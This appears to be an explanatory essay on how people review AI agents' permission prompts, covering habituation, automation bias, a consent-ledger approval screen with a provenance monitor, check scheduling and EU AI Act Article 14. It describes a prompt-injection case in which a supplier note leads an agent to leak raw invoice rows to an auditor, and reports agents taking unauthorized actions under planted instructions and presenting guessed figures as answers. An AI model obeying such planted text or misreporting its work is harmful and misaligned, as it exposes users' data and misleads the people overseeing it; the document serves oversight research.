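Anthropic's testers blocked about 17% of dangerous commands early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts, while auto mode's rate stayed flat. The obvious explanation is habituation, a weaker response to something after repeated exposure. *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), a study of how software practitioners make permission decisions, cites earlier research that found this effect with security warnings. *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues, 2026) cites research that found people also accept a consent dialog without much thought if it resembles familiar boilerplate.

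Habituation may not explain the whole fall. Anthropic doesn't say how it chose where to place the dangerous prompt. If people who click quickly were more likely to reach their fiftieth prompt before the dangerous one appeared, the later group would have contained more careless testers from the start.

The fall in detection during a session doesn't explain most of the misses, because the testers approved about 83% of the dangerous commands even early on. A company that cut the number of prompts from 100 a session to 20 might keep its reviewers' detection rate near 17%, but they would still miss five dangerous requests out of six. Some testers may have brought the habit of approving requests from their ordinary work, in which case one session with fewer prompts wouldn't remove it.

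Another likely cause is automation bias, the tendency to accept an automated system's suggestions too readily. *Automation Bias in the AI Act* (Laux and Ruschemeier, 2025) explains that psychologists mostly treat it as a problem of attention, and that it was well documented in aviation long before language models. Tiredness, workload, training, screen design and accountability for decisions can all affect it. Unlike habituation, it can affect the first request. A manager who believes the agent reads invoices accurately may approve the first one of the day without opening it.

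*From Delegation to Action Approval* (2026) surveyed 201 developers who use coding agents. Among those who carefully reviewed most or all of the code an agent wrote, 61% often approved at least one type of action without close review. The 65 developers who worked on systems where a failure could cause physical, medical or operational harm approved six of the seven action types without close review more often than the other developers did. The results are self-reported, and the survey doesn't show what caused this difference. They do suggest that a company can't assume that developers who review code carefully also read permission prompts.

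### Why a high rejection rate is not a high detection rate

According to Anthropic, users approved 93% of permission prompts in March 2026 and 97% in August. Users may have become less careful, or Claude's requests may have become better.

Users reject only 3% of these prompts but 39% of Claude's plans. The 39% covers all plans, however, and safety depends on what happens to the dangerous ones, so the difference doesn't show that a company should ask people to approve plans instead of individual actions.

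If 20 of 1,000 plans would cause serious harm, and users reject 390 plans purely because they dislike the approach, they will reject about 8 of the dangerous plans by chance and approve the other 12. If they recognize every dangerous plan, they might reject all 20 and another 370 for reasons of taste. The rejection rate is 39% in both cases. A chance rejection may not prevent the harm, because the user can ask for a different layout and then approve a revised plan that still contains the dangerous step.

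Plan review also comes too early to catch a changed account number. A fair comparison would insert a dangerous step into some plans, as Anthropic did with its prompts, and count how many users object. It would also have to check whether the agent carried out the safe plans safely.

### When a permitted step completes a forbidden workflow

Even an attentive reviewer can't detect a danger that isn't in the request. Hossain and colleagues give an example from accounting. A user asks an agent to reconcile supplier invoices and send the external auditor only the summary totals. Then:

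1. The agent reads the invoices, as it is allowed to.
2. A note from a supplier contains planted instructions, and the agent copies the raw invoice rows into a file called `report.csv`.
3. The agent asks for permission to send `report.csv` to the auditor.

The user approved this recipient, sending files is part of the task, and the file has an ordinary name, so the request looks harmless even when the action is displayed truthfully. But the file contains data the user had said should not go out. Hossain and colleagues call this a cumulative violation. A reviewer can recognize a local violation, such as sending a file to a forbidden recipient, from the request alone.

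Their Cumulative Consent Ledger (CCL) is an approval screen for such cases. It displays the user's original restriction word for word, then the exact tool, file and recipient. Above the buttons, it states the combined effect of the earlier steps and the proposed one: the attachment came from raw invoice rows, and sending it would transfer it to the auditor. The statement links to the recorded events behind it. The screen leaves the reviewer to judge whether the action is a violation.

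A monitor outside the agent collects the evidence. Whenever the agent writes a file, the monitor records where its contents may have come from. If L(z) is the set of sources behind a file z, and the agent writes a new file z′ after reading z₁ to zₖ, the rule is:

L(z′) ⊇ L(z₁) ∪ … ∪ L(zₖ)

The new file inherits every source behind every file that went into it, even if the agent used only part of them. This keeps a sensitive source on the record when the agent copies or renames something. The sources alone don't show whether the agent broke a restriction, since a legitimate summary is also calculated from the raw rows. The monitor therefore compares the restriction with the way the agent produced the file. It returns "allowed", "violation", or, if the record has gaps, "unknown".

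### Four approval screens compared

Hossain and colleagues tested the screen with 80 unpaid volunteers, each using one of four interfaces. Each volunteer made 12 decisions, for a total of 960, and half of each volunteer's decisions were about requests that broke the user's rules. The scenarios involved email and calendars, cloud documents, and procurement.

| What the reviewer saw | Unsafe requests approved | Legitimate requests approved | Median time per decision |
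|---|---|---|---|
| a short description | 55.0% | 91.7% | 16.3 seconds |
| the exact tool arguments as well | 43.3% | 90.0% | 23.4 seconds |
| also the user's restriction and a log in time order | 32.5% | 87.5% | 38.6 seconds |
| the same facts, organized as the CCL | 24.2% | 85.8% | 33.2 seconds |

Giving reviewers more of the facts produced most of the improvement, lowering unsafe approvals from 55.0% to 32.5%. Legitimate approvals fell much less, so reviewers were telling good requests from bad ones more accurately, not just rejecting more requests.

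The evidence for the last step is weaker. Reviewers approved 29 of 120 unsafe requests with the CCL and 39 of 120 with the log, which contained identical facts. After adjusting for differences between participants and scenarios, Hossain and colleagues estimate that the CCL reduced unsafe approvals by 7.9 percentage points, with a 95% interval from a reduction of 19.7 points to an increase of 3.8. The new layout may therefore help a great deal, a little, or not at all. They estimate that it reduced legitimate approvals by 1.7 points, but that interval also includes zero. The evidence that it saves time, a little over five seconds per decision, is somewhat stronger.

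The new layout didn't help reviewers catch violations that depended on a chain of steps. They approved 7 of 30 with either interface. One sentence about the combined effect may be too short to explain how data passed through three or four files, and Hossain and colleagues suggest that such cases need a diagram or a step-by-step derivation.

In real work, far fewer than half of the requests would be dangerous. If 100 out of 10,000 requests were unsafe and the error rates in the table still applied, reviewers using the short description would approve 55 unsafe requests and reject 825 legitimate ones. Reviewers using the CCL would approve about 24 unsafe requests and reject about 1,400 legitimate ones, and they would need an extra 47 hours. The CCL is probably worth using for large payments but not for routine file edits.

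The error rates would probably change, though. People who find a problem in every second request keep looking for more. Anthropic's testers encountered one dangerous prompt per session and caught 13.6% of them, while the volunteers with the shortest description caught 45%. The people, tasks and dangers all differed, so the rarity of danger can't explain the whole gap, but Hossain and colleagues expect habituation to become the main risk when violations are rare.

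### The monitor without a reviewer

The volunteers always received correct statements about the effects of an action. In practice, the monitor has to work out those effects, and a reviewer who relies on it may never learn of a violation that it misses. Hossain and colleagues therefore tested the monitor separately, on 120 steps that broke a rule and 120 matching steps that didn't:

| | Flagged as a violation | Unknown | Treated as allowed |
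|---|---|---|---|
| Steps that broke a rule | 107 | 6 | 7 |
| Steps that didn't | 5 | 2 | 113 |

It identified 95% of the local violations and 86% of the cumulative ones. When Hossain and colleagues removed its memory of earlier steps, it identified only 20% of the cumulative violations. With a general list of sensitive actions instead of the user's own restriction, it identified 37.5% and raised more false alarms.

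In another test, the monitor blocked actions without asking anyone. Two small language models worked through tasks that contained planted instructions. Unauthorized actions took place in 52 of 120 runs without the monitor and 6 with it for one model, and in 58 and 7 of 120 for the other. Each model also completed four fewer of its 120 harmless runs with the monitor on.

These results depend on complete records. When some events were missing, the monitor found only 64% of the cumulative violations, and blocking every "unknown" cut the completion of harmless tasks to 77%. The tests used repeated runs of 24 scripted attack scenarios, so they don't establish how the monitor would perform in a real company. They do suggest that it would be sensible for software to block the clear violations and for a person to receive the unknown cases with a statement of what is missing.

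### Explanations that raise confidence

The CCL links its statements to evidence because a confident summary can cause automation bias. *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues, 2026) reports this problem in three studies of Magentic-UI, a web-browsing agent, each with 12 employees of a large technology company. The participants were mostly checking finished work rather than granting permission, but a manager who reads an agent's account of an invoice faces a similar task.

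In the first study, participants asked the agent to compare the cost of aquarium passes and daily tickets for a family. Ten of the 12 completed attempts gave a wrong answer. In six, the agent estimated a child's ticket price because it couldn't find the real one, and only three of those participants noticed.

The second study compared three kinds of summary. With a flowchart of the agent's steps, participants recognized 39% of the wrong answers as wrong. With a list of the task's requirements and the agent's assumptions, they recognized 65%, but took longer. Each kind of summary was used with different tasks, which may explain part of the gap. Participants who accepted a wrong answer often said that the agent's process seemed reasonable. A reviewer could easily make the same mistake with an invoice, because "Read the invoice, found the supplier, checked the amount" sounds reasonable even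 if the agent checked the amount against the wrong contract.

For the third study, Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues built a screen that linked requirements and assumptions to the relevant steps. Participants who found an error took about 230 seconds with this screen, compared with 271 with the ordinary display. Overall accuracy barely changed, at 77% compared with 73%. But participants who missed an error were more confident with the new screen, averaging 4.8 on a seven-point scale instead of 3.6. Green check marks beside requirements that the agent had wrongly reported as met may have contributed to their confidence.

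With so few participants, the sizes of these effects are very uncertain. They are still a good reason to test an approval screen by counting the errors people find, because a designer who asked only about speed and confidence would have judged the new screen a clear success.

*When Agents Act Unwatched* (2026) adds that a short summary of many steps can hide the one at which the decisive action took place.

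### How often to ask

Asking less often has a drawback, even if people miss more after many prompts: a person who checks only the finished result may find a mistake after the agent has built another ten steps on it. *When Should Users Check?* (Zhou, Roy and colleagues, 2025) treats when to check as a scheduling problem. An agent that gets each step right 90% of the time completes ten steps without an error in about 35% of runs (0.9¹⁰).

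They observed that when something goes wrong, users typically confirm that there is a problem, go back to find the first wrong step, correct the agent, and wait while it repeats the work. Their model adds up the expected time for this. If the user last checked step i and the next check comes after step j, the expected time to finish the task is:

T(i, j) = confirm + P(no error) × V(j) + Σ P(first error at m) × [diagnose + correct + redo + V(m − 1)]

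The sum covers every step m from i + 1 to j. V(k) is the shortest expected time to finish once the user has verified everything up to step k. The program works backwards from the end of the task, choosing the next check that gives the lowest total for each starting point. In one five-step example, the first two steps succeed 70% of the time and the rest 85% to 90%. After the user has verified step 1, the model places further checks after steps 2, 3 and 5, but not after step 4 because the agent is more reliable by then.

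In an experiment with 48 participants, this schedule cut the average task time from 265 to 229 seconds, or 13.5%, compared with a single check at the end. Thirty-nine participants (81%) preferred it. Intermediate checks reduced the time by about 29% when the error came early and 2% when it came in the middle, but added 4.5% when it came late. Each confirmation also took 38% less time, because users had to consider only the latest steps.

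These results are little help in deciding how often to ask before a protected action, because the model minimizes time. In the model, an unrecoverable $1,200 payment adds only the seconds needed to repeat it. As the agent becomes more accurate, the model schedules fewer checks and could leave out the one before a payment. Zhou and colleagues suggest extending the model to include money and risk, and adding mandatory checks for high-stakes actions regardless of the agent's estimated accuracy.

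The model also assumes that every step before a confirmed check is correct. But participants failed to identify an error in 5 of the 40 trials in the researchers' own preliminary study, and Anthropic's testers missed far more. Participants in the main experiment met an error in six of their seven trials, so they had good reason to stay alert. The same schedule might work much less well over weeks of mostly correct requests.

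Asking for approval less often also shifts work to before and after the agent acts. *When Agents Act Unwatched* points out that someone must then set the limits of the agent's authority beforehand, and check the results and repair any damage afterwards. For example, a company that stops asking managers to approve $480 invoices still needs someone to audit them.

### What Article 14 requires

The EU's AI Act contains a legal duty of human oversight for high-risk AI systems, such as certain systems used in education or criminal proceedings. An agent that only pays a company's suppliers would probably not count as one. Under the law's current text, in the European Commission's *Article 14*, providers must design high-risk systems so that people can oversee them effectively while they are in use. As far as is appropriate and proportionate, the people responsible must be able to:

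- understand what the system can and cannot do, and notice when it behaves unexpectedly,
- remain aware of automation bias,
- interpret its output correctly,
- disregard, override or reverse that output, and
- stop the system safely.

For remote biometric identification, at least two competent people must separately confirm a match before anyone acts on it, with exceptions in areas such as law enforcement and border control.

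These duties don't apply yet. They were originally due to apply on August 2, 2026, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *The AI Act Implementation Timeline*. A recent amendment moved the date to December 2, 2027, for the high-risk uses listed in Annex III, and to August 2, 2028, for AI built into regulated products, according to the European Commission's *Timeline for the Implementation of the EU AI Act*.

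Article 14 doesn't set a minimum detection rate, and awareness of automation bias may do little to improve detection. In the survey of 201 developers, 73% knew of at least one security or privacy incident or worrying practice involving agents, but they didn't report more careful approval than the rest. Laux and Ruschemeier worry that providers will reduce the awareness duty to a notice to users. They note that the Act places this duty on the provider, while the organization using the system controls the workload and working conditions that contribute to the bias. They propose that the technical standards for the Act refer to current research on automation bias and hold both the provider and that organization responsible.
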